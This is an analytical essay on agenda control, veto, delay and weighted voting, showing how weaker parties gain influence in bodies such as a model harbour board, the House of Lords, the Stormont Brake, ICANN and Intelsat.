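*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) analyses votes in which an official proposes a budget and voters can only accept or reject it. The official, perhaps a school superintendent, wants the largest budget that will pass. If voters reject it, they get a fallback fixed by law, such as last year's budget or no money.

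Suppose the deciding voter wants to spend $5 million and dislikes overspending and underspending equally. If the fallback is $3 million, this voter will accept up to $7 million, because 7 is no further from 5 than 3 is. If the fallback is zero, the voter will accept up to $10 million. The worse the fallback is for the voter, the more spending the official can get. The American plan to worsen developing countries' fallback in the Uruguay Round relied on the same effect.

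Romer and Rosenthal illustrate this with a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge. In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the best size for the new bridge doesn't depend on the state of the old one, provided that replacing it is worthwhile. But the department can get voters to approve a more expensive bridge if the old one is in worse condition. If the old bridge is bad enough, they will approve a new one so expensive that every one of them would have preferred a cheaper one.

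School districts in Oregon could raise an amount that depended on their 1916 spending without asking voters. The model also predicts that districts with a low 1916 figure, and so a low or even zero fallback, would end up with higher budgets than similar districts with a high one. It follows that voters can be better off if officials may levy some tax without their approval, because voters then lose less by rejecting a proposal.

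### The power to keep a subject off the agenda

In 1983 the economists Arthur Denzau and Robert Mackay modelled a legislative committee that decides whether the full house may take up a subject. If the committee keeps the subject off the agenda, existing policy stays. If it sends a bill, the result depends on whether the house may amend the bill.

For example, suppose existing policy is at 6, the committee's favourite policy is 10 and the house's is 4. If the house could amend a bill, it would move the policy to 4, so the committee sends no bill and the policy stays at 6. If existing policy were at 2, the committee would send a bill. Policy would move to 4 if the house could amend the bill, and to 6 if the house could only accept or reject it.

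This power, usually called gatekeeping, can prevent changes that both sides want. Suppose existing policy is at 2, the committee wants 3 and the house wants 8. Both would prefer 3.5 to 2, but the committee keeps the subject off the agenda because it expects the house to move policy to 8. If the committee instead had a veto over the final decision, the house could go no further than 4, which the committee likes exactly as much as 2.

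*Gatekeeping* (Crombez, Groseclose and Krehbiel, 2005) concludes that, in general, gatekeeping is inferior to giving the same party an ordinary veto. The paper also surveys government institutions and finds that written gatekeeping rights are "rare or nonexistent". This leaves open when and why the members of a self-governing body would adopt them.

Apparent gatekeeping power may actually depend on a veto at a later stage. Shepsle and Weingast's *The Institutional Foundations of Committee Power* (1987) traces the power of committees in the US Congress to the order in which members propose, amend and veto. It gives a surprisingly large role to the last stage, the conference that settles differences between the two chambers. A committee that can undo changes in conference has less need to keep a subject off the agenda at the start.

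Members of joint bodies may have a simpler reason to keep a subject off the agenda: they dislike discussing it. In the model, members care only about the final policy. Any NATO ally could have blocked a decision at the end of a discussion with Russia, yet allies still kept subjects off the council's agenda.

Item removal gives a party more power than gatekeeping does. Gatekeeping only lets a party keep a subject off the agenda, which protects existing policy. Item removal also lets the party act alone on that subject, so it can change the policy.

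### One dispute under two rules

The harbour board example can show how much difference control of the agenda makes. Counting weeks from 1 April, the port company wants to dredge in week 0 and the fishing cooperative in week 10, when its boats are less busy. If the board makes no decision, last year's date, week 6, applies. Each party loses one point for every week between the dredging date and the date it prefers. The ferry line goes along with the port company, so the model leaves it out.

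The port company would also like the cooperative to move its moorings, because the dredger would then finish sooner. This benefit of joint action, *b*, is worth 3 points to the port company, as much as dredging three weeks nearer its favourite date. The cooperative moves its moorings only if the two sides agree on a date, and for simplicity it loses no points by moving them.

Suppose first that the cooperative has a veto. Without a deal, dredging takes place in week 6, which costs the port company 6 points and the cooperative 4. The cooperative therefore rejects any date before week 6. The port company will accept dates up to week 9, because a nine-week delay costs it 9 points but it gains 3 from the moved moorings. Any deal must therefore fall between weeks 6 and 9. If they share the gains evenly, they choose week 7.5, and each is 1.5 points better off than without a deal.

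Now suppose the port company may take the item off the board's agenda and hire the dredger itself. Without a deal, it will dredge in week 0, in which case it loses nothing and the cooperative loses 10 points. The cooperative would accept any date after week 0, but the port company won't accept a date after week 3, because it would lose more from the longer delay than the moorings are worth. An even split of the gains puts the date at week 1.5.

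The cooperative has a seat on the board and may refuse its help under both rules. But when the port company can act alone, the cooperative can move the date at most three weeks from the one the port company would choose by itself. Under item removal, then, the value of the weaker party's cooperation limits its influence, no matter how badly the decision hurts that party. If the cooperative lost 100 points a week instead of one point, the port company still wouldn't go past week 3, unless the cooperative could pay it to.

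The ends of each range show what the power to propose is worth. A side that can make a single final offer will choose the date that the other side only just accepts. Under a veto, the port company would offer week 6 and the cooperative week 9. Under removal, the port company would offer week 0 and the cooperative week 3. The cooperative therefore does better with a veto and no say over the proposals (week 6) than by writing every proposal on a board from which the port company can remove items (week 3).

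### When the threat to act alone matters

The figure of 1.5 weeks assumes, as is common in bargaining theory, that the parties measure their gains from what each would get if the port company acted alone. In *An outside option experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) call this treatment of outside options naive. In their analysis, an outside option affects the deal only if the party that holds it would do better by using it.

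On the harbour board, last year's date stands while the talks continue. If the parties measured their gains from that date, they would settle on week 7.5, as they do under a veto. But the port company would be 4.5 points worse off in week 7.5 than if it acted alone, so it would leave. The cooperative must therefore offer week 3, which is just enough to keep the company in the talks, and as the weaker party it gets the full value of its cooperation instead of half.

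Binmore and colleagues tested both approaches in a bargaining experiment, and theirs predicted the outcomes better than the conventional one. This suggests that weaker parties may end up near the top of their range, although the top is still week 3 in both approaches. The result also depends on how much each side loses by continuing to talk, which a rule on delay can change.

### Raising the value of cooperation

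The weaker party has more influence if the other side needs it more. For each value of *b*, the table shows the possible dates and the date that splits the gains evenly.

| Value of cooperation (*b*) | Possible dates with a veto | Even split with a veto | Possible dates with removal | Even split with removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Week 6 only | 6 | Week 0 only | 0 |
| 1 | 6 to 7 | 6.5 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 |
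| 3 | 6 to 9 | 7.5 | 0 to 3 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 6 to 10 | 9 | 0 to 6 | 3 |

With an even split, each extra point of *b* moves the date by half a week under either rule. The gap between the rules stays at six weeks, the distance between the port company's favourite date and last year's. Under removal, *b* would have to be 12 for an even split to bring the cooperative back to week 6. So a weaker party that is fairly happy with existing policy has much more to gain from a veto than from making itself useful, unless the stronger party needs its help a great deal.

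When *b* is zero, the cooperative can argue but has nothing to bargain with. Last year's date is then still protected under a veto, but not under removal.

In practice *b* can include troops, information, money, access to territory or the support of outsiders. Thompson argues in *Coercion Through IOs* that powerful states often pursue coercive policies through international organisations, even when they could act alone, because an organisation's involvement gives foreign leaders and their publics information about what the state intends and what its policy will lead to. This information affects how much support they give.

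Thompson's argument applies to organisations whose members have varied and representative preferences. Outsiders would learn little from the approval of a group of close friends. A weaker party that often disagrees may therefore be more useful to the stronger one than a loyal follower, because its consent is more convincing. But the stronger party will stop asking for consent if the weaker one always refuses.

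### Making removal expensive

Removing the item may also harm the port company. Other harbour users may trust it less, or the cooperative may refuse to help with later projects. Call this loss *k*. The port company now loses *k* by acting alone, so it will accept any date up to week *b* + *k*. The limit rises from week 3 to week 4 if *k* is 1, and to week 6 if *k* is 3.

The loss *k* could come from future dealings. Suppose the two sides expect to cooperate on two later projects, and the port company expects to gain 1.5 points from each. If removing the dredging item would end that cooperation, *k* is 3. A party that expects few later dealings has less to lose, so a threat to withhold future help may become less effective as a project nears its end.

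Once *k* exceeds 6, the port company would rather keep last year's date than act alone. It still has the right to remove the item but no reason to use it, so the cooperative has in effect gained a veto. With an even split, the settlement jumps from about week 4.5 when *k* is just under 6 to week 7.5 when it is just over 6, because the cooperative no longer has to fear dredging in week 0.

If Binmore and colleagues' approach is correct, the right to remove an item loses its force sooner. The cooperative would have to concede something only if the port company preferred acting alone to week 7.5, which it no longer does once *k* reaches 4.5.

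In the model, the weaker party therefore has a reason to want removal to be public and embarrassing. A written rule that allows removal without explanation lowers *k*, because critics find it harder to object to a step everyone agreed to in advance.

### Threatening to leave

A weaker party can also threaten to leave the joint body. The economist Albert Hirschman called leaving "exit" and complaining from inside "voice" in a 1970 book on how people respond when a firm or organisation gets worse. Exit hurts only an organisation that wants the person to stay, so the threat can be weaker than it seems.

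Clark, Golder and Golder (2017), in *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics*, model a game between a citizen and a government that has taken a benefit worth 1 from the citizen. The citizen can leave, accept the loss, or complain, which subtracts some amount from the citizen's payoff. If the citizen complains, the government either returns the benefit or ignores the complaint. If it ignores the complaint, the citizen decides whether to leave.

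The solution starts from the last step. A citizen whose complaint has failed will leave only if leaving is better than putting up with the loss. If the citizen would stay, the government can safely ignore the complaint. If the citizen would leave, the government compares the benefit it took with the value of keeping the citizen, and gives the benefit back only if the citizen is worth more. Voice therefore works only when the citizen can credibly leave and the government depends on the citizen. Even then, the citizen won't complain if complaining is too burdensome or leaving is attractive enough.

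Like the port company on the harbour board, the government won't concede more than the other side's help is worth. The harbour example hasn't yet included the citizen's side, which is what the weaker party could get elsewhere. Suppose the cooperative could move its boats down the coast, and that this would leave it as well off as dredging in week 2. It would then refuse any earlier date, so the possible deals under removal would run from week 2 to week 3. A better outside option raises the least the cooperative will accept without changing the most the port company will give. If moving were as good for the cooperative as dredging in week 4, there would be no deal and the cooperative would leave.

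The threat to leave is often too drastic for a dispute over one item. If the board deals with ten such items a year and the cooperative gains 1.5 points from each, leaving over one would forfeit 13.5 points on the other nine. The port company will not believe the cooperative would do this to gain another week and a half. Norway is in a similar position when it dislikes a single EU law but depends on the rest of the EEA agreement.

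Clark and colleagues also let the government first decide whether to take the benefit. If it depends on a citizen who can leave, it doesn't take the benefit, so the citizen never has to complain. The most influential parties may therefore be among the quietest. Silence can also mean that a party has given up, and outsiders can't easily tell which it is. Clark and colleagues give the example of East Germany, where most people stayed quiet under a government that seemed not to need their support. In May 1989 Hungary opened its border with Austria, which gave East Germans a way out. Large protests followed, and the government eventually gave in.

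Both sides can lose when one leaves. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, an essay first published in 1974, Hirschman (1980) admits that the original book too readily assumed that leaving involves little loss. For example, a firm may spend time and money teaching a supplier to make a specialised part, and the supplier may contribute too. Both would lose this investment if they parted, so both have a reason to talk when something goes wrong. A weaker party may thus gain influence by getting the stronger one to invest early in their joint work, although the weaker party's own investment will also make it harder to leave.

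### What people do in experiments

Experiments confirm that agenda control matters, but those who hold it gain less than the simplest models predict. In *On Using the Agenda to Influence Group Decisions*, Levine and Plott (1975) combined a mathematical model with experiments and a practical application. They concluded that the way a group sorts its options for adoption or elimination has a large and systematic effect on its choice.

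Eavey and Miller (1983), in *Bureaucratic Agenda Control*, tested the kind of take-it-or-leave-it power that Romer and Rosenthal describe, using experiments in which one participant had a monopoly on the agenda of a voting body. They found that the monopoly gave its holder a good bargaining position, but not the power to impose a favourite outcome. The simplest prediction gives the holder more power than this: they get the best outcome for themselves among all those the voters prefer to the fallback. On the harbour board, that prediction would mean that a port company with control of the proposals and the right of removal could insist on week 0.

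Voters might reject an offer that gives them almost nothing, even if doing so leaves them slightly worse off. If governments and companies behave the same way, a weaker party can expect something between the two ends of the range. But a laboratory participant can reject a bad offer out of annoyance and lose little, while a government may be less free to do so.

Agenda setters also bargain with one another. In later experiments, Eavey and Miller (1995) gave different subcommittees control of different subjects. The subcommittees made deals across subjects, although one theory had predicted that each would use its power separately. These deals determined how much their agenda control was worth. A weaker party might therefore do better with control over one subject that others care about than with a small say on every subject.

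In *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, Fischbacher and Schudy studied committees that voted on a known series of yes-or-no proposals. In some groups the order was fixed in advance, and in others a chair chose it. Chairs arranged the order to suit themselves, but members still traded votes and did little to punish the chairs. This seems to be because chairs returned other members' support more often than ordinary members did. In the harbour model, this would mean that a stronger party can keep *k* low by being generous on other items.

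Giving a second participant the power to propose may not help much either. Eavey (1987), in *Bureaucratic Competition and Agenda Control*, used three-person committees to test whether competition between proposers would weaken their control over the outcome, and found that adding a second proposer was not enough by itself. A weaker party that wins the right to propose its own texts therefore does not necessarily break the other side's control.

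### What the model leaves out

Romer and Rosenthal acknowledged that their model was simplified. It has a single vote, with no coalitions or deals across votes, and the proposer knows exactly what voters want. A year later, in *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (1979), they examined uncertain turnout and a series of votes. The harbour example makes some of the same simplifications, and removing them can help or hurt the weaker party.

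The cooperative may not know how much the port company values its help. Suppose the cooperative thinks *b* is equally likely to be 3 or 8 and can make only one offer. If it asks for week 3, the port company will certainly agree. If it asks for week 8, it has an even chance of getting that date and otherwise faces dredging in week 0, so on average it gets week 4. A cooperative that cares only about the average date will ask for week 8, and the talks will fail half the time even though a deal was possible. The port company could say that *b* is only 3, but the cooperative would have no reason to believe it, because the company would say the same if *b* were 8.

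Expertise can give the stronger party a separate advantage. If the port company had the only survey of the channel, for instance, the cooperative would struggle to judge which dates were feasible. In *Sources of Bureaucratic Influence*, Altfeld and Miller (1984) distinguished between the influence officials get by knowing more than a committee and the influence they get by controlling its agenda, and varied both in the same experimental setting.

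The stronger side may also be divided. Suppose the port company can act without the cooperative only if the ferry line agrees, and the ferry line prefers week 4. The ferry line would reject any date before week 2, because that would be further from week 4 than last year's date is. The earliest date the port company could get without the cooperative would then be week 2, and the latest date it would accept in a deal would rise from week 3 to week 5. If the ferry line preferred week 6 or later, it would block any earlier date, and the cooperative would be as safe as if it had a veto. The weaker party may therefore gain more from one ally on the stronger side than from a better speaking slot.

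The model's most important omission is persuasion, which isn't subject to the limit on bargaining. The model assumes that the port company's favourite date is fixed. Suppose the cooperative convinces the company that spring tides will wash silt back into the channel and that week 2 would be better for the port itself. The company would then choose week 2 even when acting alone, and the possible deals would run from week 2 to week 5. With an even split, the date would move from week 1.5 to week 3.5. To get the same result by bargaining alone, the cooperative would have to raise the value of its help from 3 to 7.

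Persuasion is most likely to work when the stronger party is unsure what it wants. Hirschman argues that voice is especially useful for services such as day care, where demand may arise before anyone knows how to provide them well. A parent who moves a child elsewhere without explanation gives the provider much less information than one who says what was wrong. On the harbour board, the cooperative has a better chance of changing the port company's mind about tides and silt than about whether the port should make money in spring. It must still get the port company to consider its argument before the dredger arrives.

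## Delay, a duty to answer, and override

The port company has no reason to wait for the cooperative's argument about silt unless a rule requires it to. The harbour board could require the company to wait two months after an objection, answer the objection in writing, or win a larger vote before going ahead. Under any of these rules, an objection makes it harder for the stronger party to proceed, but it can still do so by meeting the requirement.

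### What a delay costs

Suppose the port company wants to deepen the channel for larger ships. The deeper channel would bring in £1 million if work started today, but that figure falls by 2 per cent with each month of delay, because ships sign contracts with other ports. A two-month delay leaves 0.98 × 0.98, or about 96 per cent, of the value and costs the company about £40,000. A one-year delay leaves about 78 per cent and costs about £215,000. In general, if a decision loses a share *r* of its remaining value each month, a delay of *n* months costs 1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup> of its original value.

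If the cooperative can delay the work by at most a year, the company would concede up to £215,000 to avoid the delay. In the harbour model, delay adds to *k*, the stronger party's loss from acting alone.

| Value lost each month | Lost in two months | Lost in six months | Lost in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1% | 3% | 6% |
| 2% | 4% | 11% | 22% |
| 10% | 19% | 47% | 72% |

The same delay gives a party more influence where events move fast. At 10 per cent a month, a two-month wait costs almost as much as a year's wait at 2 per cent a month. A right to delay a decision by two months may therefore give a party very little influence over a new bridge, but quite a lot over a product that competitors are about to match.

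This influence shrinks as the delay goes on. Nine months into a year's wait, a deal can save the company only the last three months, which cost about 6 per cent of what is left. A weaker party that wants a concession should usually settle early. Its threat to delay also has to be believable, which is harder if it would lose from the delay too. If the fishing boats also need a deeper channel, the company may expect the cooperative to give way.

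A delay is in effect a veto if the stronger party would no longer want to go ahead when it ends. Suppose a company's project would bring a benefit of £1 million if done now, and the work costs £700,000 whenever it is done. If the benefit shrinks by 2 per cent a month, it falls below the cost after 18 months, and at 10 per cent a month it does so after four. Even a short delay can have the same effect if it runs past a deadline, for example if the only suitable dredger leaves for another job in June.

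### The House of Lords

Britain's House of Lords, whose members are not elected by the public, could once permanently block almost any bill from the elected House of Commons. The Parliament Act 1911 replaced most of this veto with a power to delay bills for two years, spread over three sessions of parliament. The Parliament Act 1949 cut the delay to one year over two sessions, according to a UK Parliament paper on the two acts. The government used the 1911 Act to pass the 1949 Act without the Lords' consent. Opponents of a ban on hunting later argued in court that this made the 1949 Act invalid, but they lost.

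As amended, the 1911 Act works like this for most bills:

1. The Commons passes a bill and sends it to the Lords at least a month before the session ends.
2. The Lords reject it, run out of time, or insist on changes that the Commons won't accept.
3. In the next session the Commons passes the same bill again, at least a year after its first main debate on it, and again gives the Lords a month.
4. If the Lords still don't pass it, the Speaker of the Commons certifies that the House has followed the rules, and the bill can become law without the Lords. No court may question the certificate.

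In practice the delay is at least 13 months, according to *The Parliament Act 1911* (2024), a guide by the Hansard Society, which studies parliament. The delay is one month for bills purely about taxes and public money. The Lords keep a full veto over bills that start in their own house and over any bill to extend a parliament beyond five years, so a Commons majority can't postpone an election by itself.

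The Commons has used the main procedure only seven times since 1911, most recently for the hunting ban of 2004. Three other times it brought a bill back in a second session and the Lords then agreed to it. One of these bills, a 1976 bill to nationalise aircraft makers and shipyards, passed after the government dropped ship repairers from it.

How often the Act is used is a poor measure of the rule's effect, though. A public lawyer writing in LabourList's *The fate of the assisted dying bill* (2026) argues that the Commons rarely needs to use the Act because the Lords know they can't win in the end. The Hansard Society also thinks the Lords often back down in the first session, but says nobody can accurately estimate how often. Governments make concessions too. The Commons accepts a great many of the Lords' amendments for various reasons, including that some are simply improvements, so nobody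 can tell how many a government accepted to avoid a year's delay.

The Act makes compromise easier by letting a government make an offer without weakening its position. When the Commons passes a bill for the second time, it can suggest amendments without putting them into the text. If the Lords accept the amendments and ask for nothing else, the bill passes in the ordinary way. If they refuse, the Commons can still insist on the original bill.

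The rule that the bill must stay the same also protects the Lords. The government may update dates and include changes the Lords made, but it can't respond to a refusal with a harsher bill and still use the procedure. Hungary had no such protection when the other EU leaders went ahead with a stronger text on Ukraine.

### When the Lords' delay can stop a bill

A fixed delay becomes a veto if the stronger party has less time left than the delay lasts. In early 2024 the UK government was trying to pass a bill to help it send asylum seekers to Rwanda. The Hansard Society's *Two houses go to war* pointed out that the parliament had only nine months left, too few for the 13-month procedure for overriding the Lords. The Lords could have blocked this bill, or any other, until the election, but they gave way that April after several rounds of amendments. If they had held out, the bill would have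 died, because Labour won the July election and scrapped the Rwanda plan. An unelected house may be reluctant to use all the power it has near the end of a parliament.

Where debating time is fixed, a handful of members can use it up without winning a vote. In June 2025 the Commons passed a bill to allow assisted dying in England and Wales. The bill came from an individual member, Kim Leadbeater, and parliament debates such bills only on Fridays. AP's *Time runs out for assisted dying bill for England and Wales* (2026) reported that opponents in the Lords then put forward more than 1,200 amendments, apparently a record for a bill that did not come from the government, and that time for debate ran out the following April. Seven peers had tabled or sponsored more than 800 of these amendments, according to LBC's *Over 100 peers say Lords ‘failed’ on assisted dying*.

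Supporters hoped to get round the Lords with the Parliament Act. Charlie Falconer, who was guiding the bill through the Lords, thought it could become law in spring 2027 (interview in The Independent, *Assisted dying supporters reject bullying claims as use of Parliament Act raised*). But nobody had ever used the Act for a private member's bill, as Rozenberg noted in *Assisted dying revived?*, and supporters first needed an MP who had a high place in the ballot for debating time and was willing to use it for this bill. They found one, Lauren Edwards, but on 11 September 2026 the Commons rejected an almost identical bill by 286 to 270 (Los Angeles Times, *U.K. lawmakers vote down bill to allow assisted dying*, 2026).

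The delay was only one cause. The majority for the bill had already shrunk from 55 to 23 before it reached the Lords. Medical colleges had raised serious concerns, and the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abstained, whereas his predecessor had voted in favour. But the majority of 23 would have been enough if the Lords had finished considering the bill in the first session. The procedure requires the Commons to back the same bill twice, a year apart, so it protects the weaker house most when support in the stronger one is narrow.

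Whether this is a fault depends on the purpose of the delay. It worked if the purpose is to let people think again, since enough MPs did so to change the result, but it failed if the purpose is to give the Lords time to improve a bill. More than a hundred peers wrote to MPs before the vote to say that a small minority had prevented the house from doing its job.

Rules that allow delays also need to limit their repeated use. In the Northern Ireland Assembly, 30 members can sign a "petition of concern" to make a measure require support from both unionists and nationalists instead of a simple majority. Each petition starts a 14-day consideration period. In *Assembly Committee on Procedures Brings Forward New Procedures on Petitions of Concern*, the Assembly announced proposed rules to stop members from chaining petitions together, which could otherwise prolong the delay for as long as they had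 measures to petition against.

### The Stormont Brake

Thirty members of the same Assembly can also object to changes in EU law. Northern Ireland still has to follow many EU rules on goods, so that its border with the Republic of Ireland can stay open, but nobody represents it with a vote in Brussels. In 2023 the UK and the EU agreed on a mechanism called the Stormont Brake, after the Assembly's home. *The Windsor Framework (Democratic Scrutiny) Regulations 2023* set out the steps on the British side:

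1. The EU publishes a law that amends or replaces one already in force in Northern Ireland. This starts a scrutiny period of two months.
2. Once the UK government has notified it, an Assembly committee has five working days to decide whether to hold an inquiry. It must report at least 15 working days before the two months end.
3. At least 30 of the 90 members sign a notice with detailed reasons. They must come from two or more parties, though an independent can stand in for a second party. The notice is due ten working days before the end.
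4. The Secretary of State for Northern Ireland, a UK minister, decides whether the notice meets the legal tests. The new law must differ significantly from the old one. It must also have a significant impact specific to everyday life in Northern Ireland that is liable to persist.
5. If the notice passes, the UK informs the EU, and two weeks later the new version doesn't apply in Northern Ireland. The old version does.

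A notice that gets through all five steps could keep a change out of Northern Ireland indefinitely, not just delay it. The UK and the EU must then discuss the new version, and normally the UK may not accept it unless the Assembly backs it with support from both communities. The EU can respond with "remedial measures".

The fourth step is the difficult one. The minister must accept a notice that meets the tests, and may not take possible EU retaliation into account. But the minister decides whether the notice meets them, and words like "significant" leave plenty of room for discretion. Getting thirty signatures is easier. Phinnemore, a political scientist at Queen's University Belfast, noted that more than thirty unionist members had voted against applying another EU law in March 2024, many because they objected on principle to EU law in Northern Ireland.

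The first notice came on 20 December 2024, when 35 members objected to new EU rules on classifying and labelling chemicals. A month later the minister, Hilary Benn, refused it in his *Letter from the Secretary of State for Northern Ireland*. He left open whether the new rules differed enough from the old ones and refused on the second test. He wrote that labelling rules in Northern Ireland already differed from those in Great Britain, and nobody had told the government that this caused trouble. He added that most companies affected also sold to the EU and would have to change their labels anyway. Some rules had transition periods of up to 60 months, and firms typically redesigned labels every 30 to 36 months. The members also hadn't named any product that might disappear from the shops.

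Benn did say that the government would take steps to avoid new trade barriers within the UK and would consult on applying the same labelling rules throughout the country. He called this a direct result of the members' scrutiny, and said in The Independent's *Northern Ireland Secretary insists Stormont Brake process has ‘worked’* that he had dealt with their concerns sensibly. Gavin Robinson, leader of the Democratic Unionist Party, accused the government of "surrendering to EU diktats", as The Irish Times' *UK government refuses unionist request to use post-Brexit Stormont Brake* (2025) reported.

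Both reactions are understandable. The members had asked the government to keep an EU rule out of Northern Ireland, and it offered to consider rules for the whole UK that might well follow the EU's. Such rules could remove the trade barrier the members had complained about, but would do nothing for those who objected to following EU rules. The government had also promised in its manifesto to protect trade within the UK, so it might have made the offer without the notice.

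Delay in the House of Lords puts pressure on the government, because a bill held up there stays out of force. An EU law, however, takes effect on its own timetable while the Assembly is examining it, so the two-month period puts pressure only on the objectors. The stronger party can also shorten the weaker party's time by giving notice late. According to The Irish News' *Committee ‘left impotent’ after not being alerted to new EU laws*, members heard that the UK government had notified the committee late about two regulations.

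A March 2026 House of Lords Library briefing describes broad agreement that the deadlines are too tight, and cites witnesses who thought politicians had "oversold" the Brake. The Assembly's committee wanted more time overall, but the government promised only more freedom to divide up the existing two months, a change that will require legislation.

The committee's August 2026 inquiry into changes to EU rules on machinery that uses AI shows how little evidence it can gather in this time. Its public survey ran for ten days and got no responses, though one regulator sent an email. The committee concluded that the changes met neither of the Brake's tests, according to the Northern Ireland Assembly's *Inquiry into Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). That was probably right for a technical amendment, but with only a few weeks in August, the committee would have struggled to find a hidden problem.

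### Government advice at ICANN

Governments, usually the stronger party, are the weaker one at ICANN, the Californian non-profit that coordinates the internet's domain names. They advise its board through a Governmental Advisory Committee, whose chair sits on the board without a vote.

Under the bylaws that ICANN adopted in 2016, the board must take the committee's advice on public policy into account and give reasons if it acts against that advice. If the committee adopts advice by consensus, meaning that no member formally objects, the board can reject it only by a vote of at least 60 per cent. The board and the committee must then try in good faith to find a solution that both can accept. If they can't, the board may go ahead, but its final decision must explain why it did not follow the advice.

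The 60 per cent threshold requires only one more vote than a bare majority of the full board. The board has 16 voting members, so rejection takes ten votes instead of nine. The extra vote matters only if the board is closely divided. The need for consensus probably limits the governments more, since the advice loses its protection if a single government objects.

The dispute over the domain .amazon shows both effects of an objection, delay and a demand for reasons. The retailer Amazon applied for it in 2012. Brazil and Peru objected because Amazon is also the name of a region they share with other countries. The United States at first blocked consensus, but in July 2013 it stayed neutral, and the committee advised ICANN to refuse the application. The board followed this advice in May 2014.

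Amazon then went to an independent review panel, which found in July 2017 that the board had deferred to the governments without judging for itself whether they had good public policy reasons. The committee had given the board no reasons. The panel recommended that the board look at the application again. ICANN spent nearly two years trying to help the company and the eight countries of the Amazon region reach a deal. The talks failed, and in May 2019 the board accepted the company's own proposal. The domain entered the internet's root directory in 2020. Amazon promised to block some names of cultural importance to the region and to let the governments use a few addresses.

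The governments got a delay of about seven years and modest concessions. A decision that lost 2 per cent of its value each month would lose more than 80 per cent over seven years. But a delay puts little pressure on a party that can easily do without the thing delayed, and Amazon's loss was presumably far smaller because it could go on selling through its existing website.

The case is a weak test of the 60 per cent rule, which did not exist when the governments first objected. The rule did not apply later either, because in late 2017 the committee advised ICANN only to keep helping the two sides negotiate. The board could therefore approve the domain without formally rejecting consensus advice.

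### Whether giving reasons changes decisions

In the Amazon dispute, a missing explanation did change the outcome, but to the governments' disadvantage. An outside panel could examine how the board had made its decision and recommend that it start again. The 2016 bylaws now require the committee to give the board a rationale with its advice. A weaker party may have to give reasons for its own position if it wants the stronger party to explain its decisions.

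Benn had to explain his own refusal, and he did so in a detailed letter. A court could have reviewed his decision, although British courts mostly consider whether a minister acted lawfully, not whether the minister was right. Nothing in the letter suggests that having to write it brought him closer to accepting the notice. Members did learn from it that their evidence had lacked named products, and businesses that sell in Northern Ireland but not in the EU. The regulations let members submit another notice about the same law, but too little of the two months was left for them to use this information, so it could only help them with a different law.

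An earlier case went better for the Assembly. Its members raised concerns about an EU plan to ban dental amalgam, the material in metal fillings. In his letter, Benn credits them with helping to find a solution that avoided unacceptable effects on dentists and patients. This is the government's own account, but the case led to a practical change, not just an explanation. The UK also had a reason to side with the members, since its health service would have borne some of the cost.

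An explanation is least useful when it comes after the decision has effectively been made. The UK government must explain itself to Parliament if it agrees to add an entirely new EU law to Northern Ireland's list without the Assembly's support. It has done so at least once, after an Assembly vote failed to win support from both communities. According to the House of Lords Library, a Lords committee regretted that the government had published its reasoning for such additions only five days before the meeting that would approve them.

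A rule can avoid this by making the stronger party answer before it acts. Suppose the port company must reply to the cooperative's point about silt before it sends the dredger, and an independent engineer can send back a reply that ignores the evidence. Each inadequate reply delays the dredging, so the company has a reason to take its first reply seriously. It can still dredge in spring if the engineer accepts its reply, even if the cooperative doesn't.

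## Weighted votes that need some support from the weaker side

A weighted vote can force the port company to find some support, whereas a rule that only makes it wait or write a good answer lets it go ahead without any. Suppose the harbour board gives its members votes in proportion to the money they put in: 60 for the port company, 22 for the ferry line and 18 for the fishing cooperative. If a simple majority is enough, the port company decides everything alone. If a decision needs 75 votes, the port company must win over one of the other two, but it can choose which. Neither can stop a decision alone, though together they can.

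Small changes in the threshold can greatly change each party's power. At 80 votes, the port company needs the ferry line's support, so the ferry line has a veto and the cooperative's 18 votes never affect a decision. At 83, all three must agree, so each has a veto. Raising the threshold from 75 to 80 would therefore hurt the cooperative, while raising it to 83 would help. Even at 75, the cooperative has no influence if the ferry line always sides with the port company.

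### Counting decisive votes

The Banzhaf index measures how often each voter's support is decisive. A voter is decisive in a group that has enough votes to pass a decision but would not have enough without that voter. Each voter's index is the number of groups in which they are decisive, divided by the sum of these counts for all voters.

On the harbour board with a threshold of 75, three groups can pass a decision: the port company with the ferry line, the port company with the cooperative, and all three together. The port company is decisive in all three, while the ferry line and the cooperative are each decisive only as the port company's sole partner. The counts are 3, 1 and 1, so the port company has 3/5 of the power and the others have 1/5 each, although the ferry line has more votes than the cooperative. With a threshold of 80, the port company and the ferry line have 1/2 each and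 the cooperative has none.

The index describes only the voting rule. It treats every possible group as equally likely and leaves out what the voters want, who writes the proposals and what happens if a vote fails. But it can show that a member's votes can never change the result, which is easy to miss when that member has 18 per cent of the votes.

### How Intelsat voted from 1964

Intelsat's members had to choose thresholds of this kind. By early 1964, only the United States had developed and launched communications satellites. The US State Department's *Position Paper for the United States Delegation* (1964), prepared for talks with European governments in Rome that February, says that American bargaining power "may well be at its peak" in the system's early years. American officials expected the Europeans to demand assurances about the eventual organisation in return for letting an American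 company, Comsat, run the system at first.

Comsat wanted to negotiate with one country at a time, but the Europeans insisted on negotiating together. *Memorandum From the Legal Adviser (Chayes) to the Under Secretary of State* reports a British official's remark that Britain and France agreed on every point and were leading the rest of Europe. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States demanded that Canada, Japan and Australia join the negotiations as a counterweight.

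The governments opened an interim agreement for signature that August. Each member's share of the votes on the governing committee equalled its share of the system's costs. The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966) lists the United States at 61 per cent, Britain at 8.4, France and West Germany at 6.1 each, Canada at 3.75, Australia at 2.75, Italy at 2.2, and Japan and Switzerland at 2 each. Ten smaller European members shared the remaining 5.7. A member needed 1.5 per cent for a seat of its own, but smaller members could combine their shares to get one.

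Countries that joined later could hold at most 17 per cent between them, and everyone else's share shrank in proportion. Newcomers could therefore reduce the American share from 61 per cent to no less than about 50.6 per cent (61 × 0.83). Forethought gives a starting share of 60.1 per cent and a minimum of 50.5, but the treaty and Simsarian's *Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1965) both give a starting share of 61.

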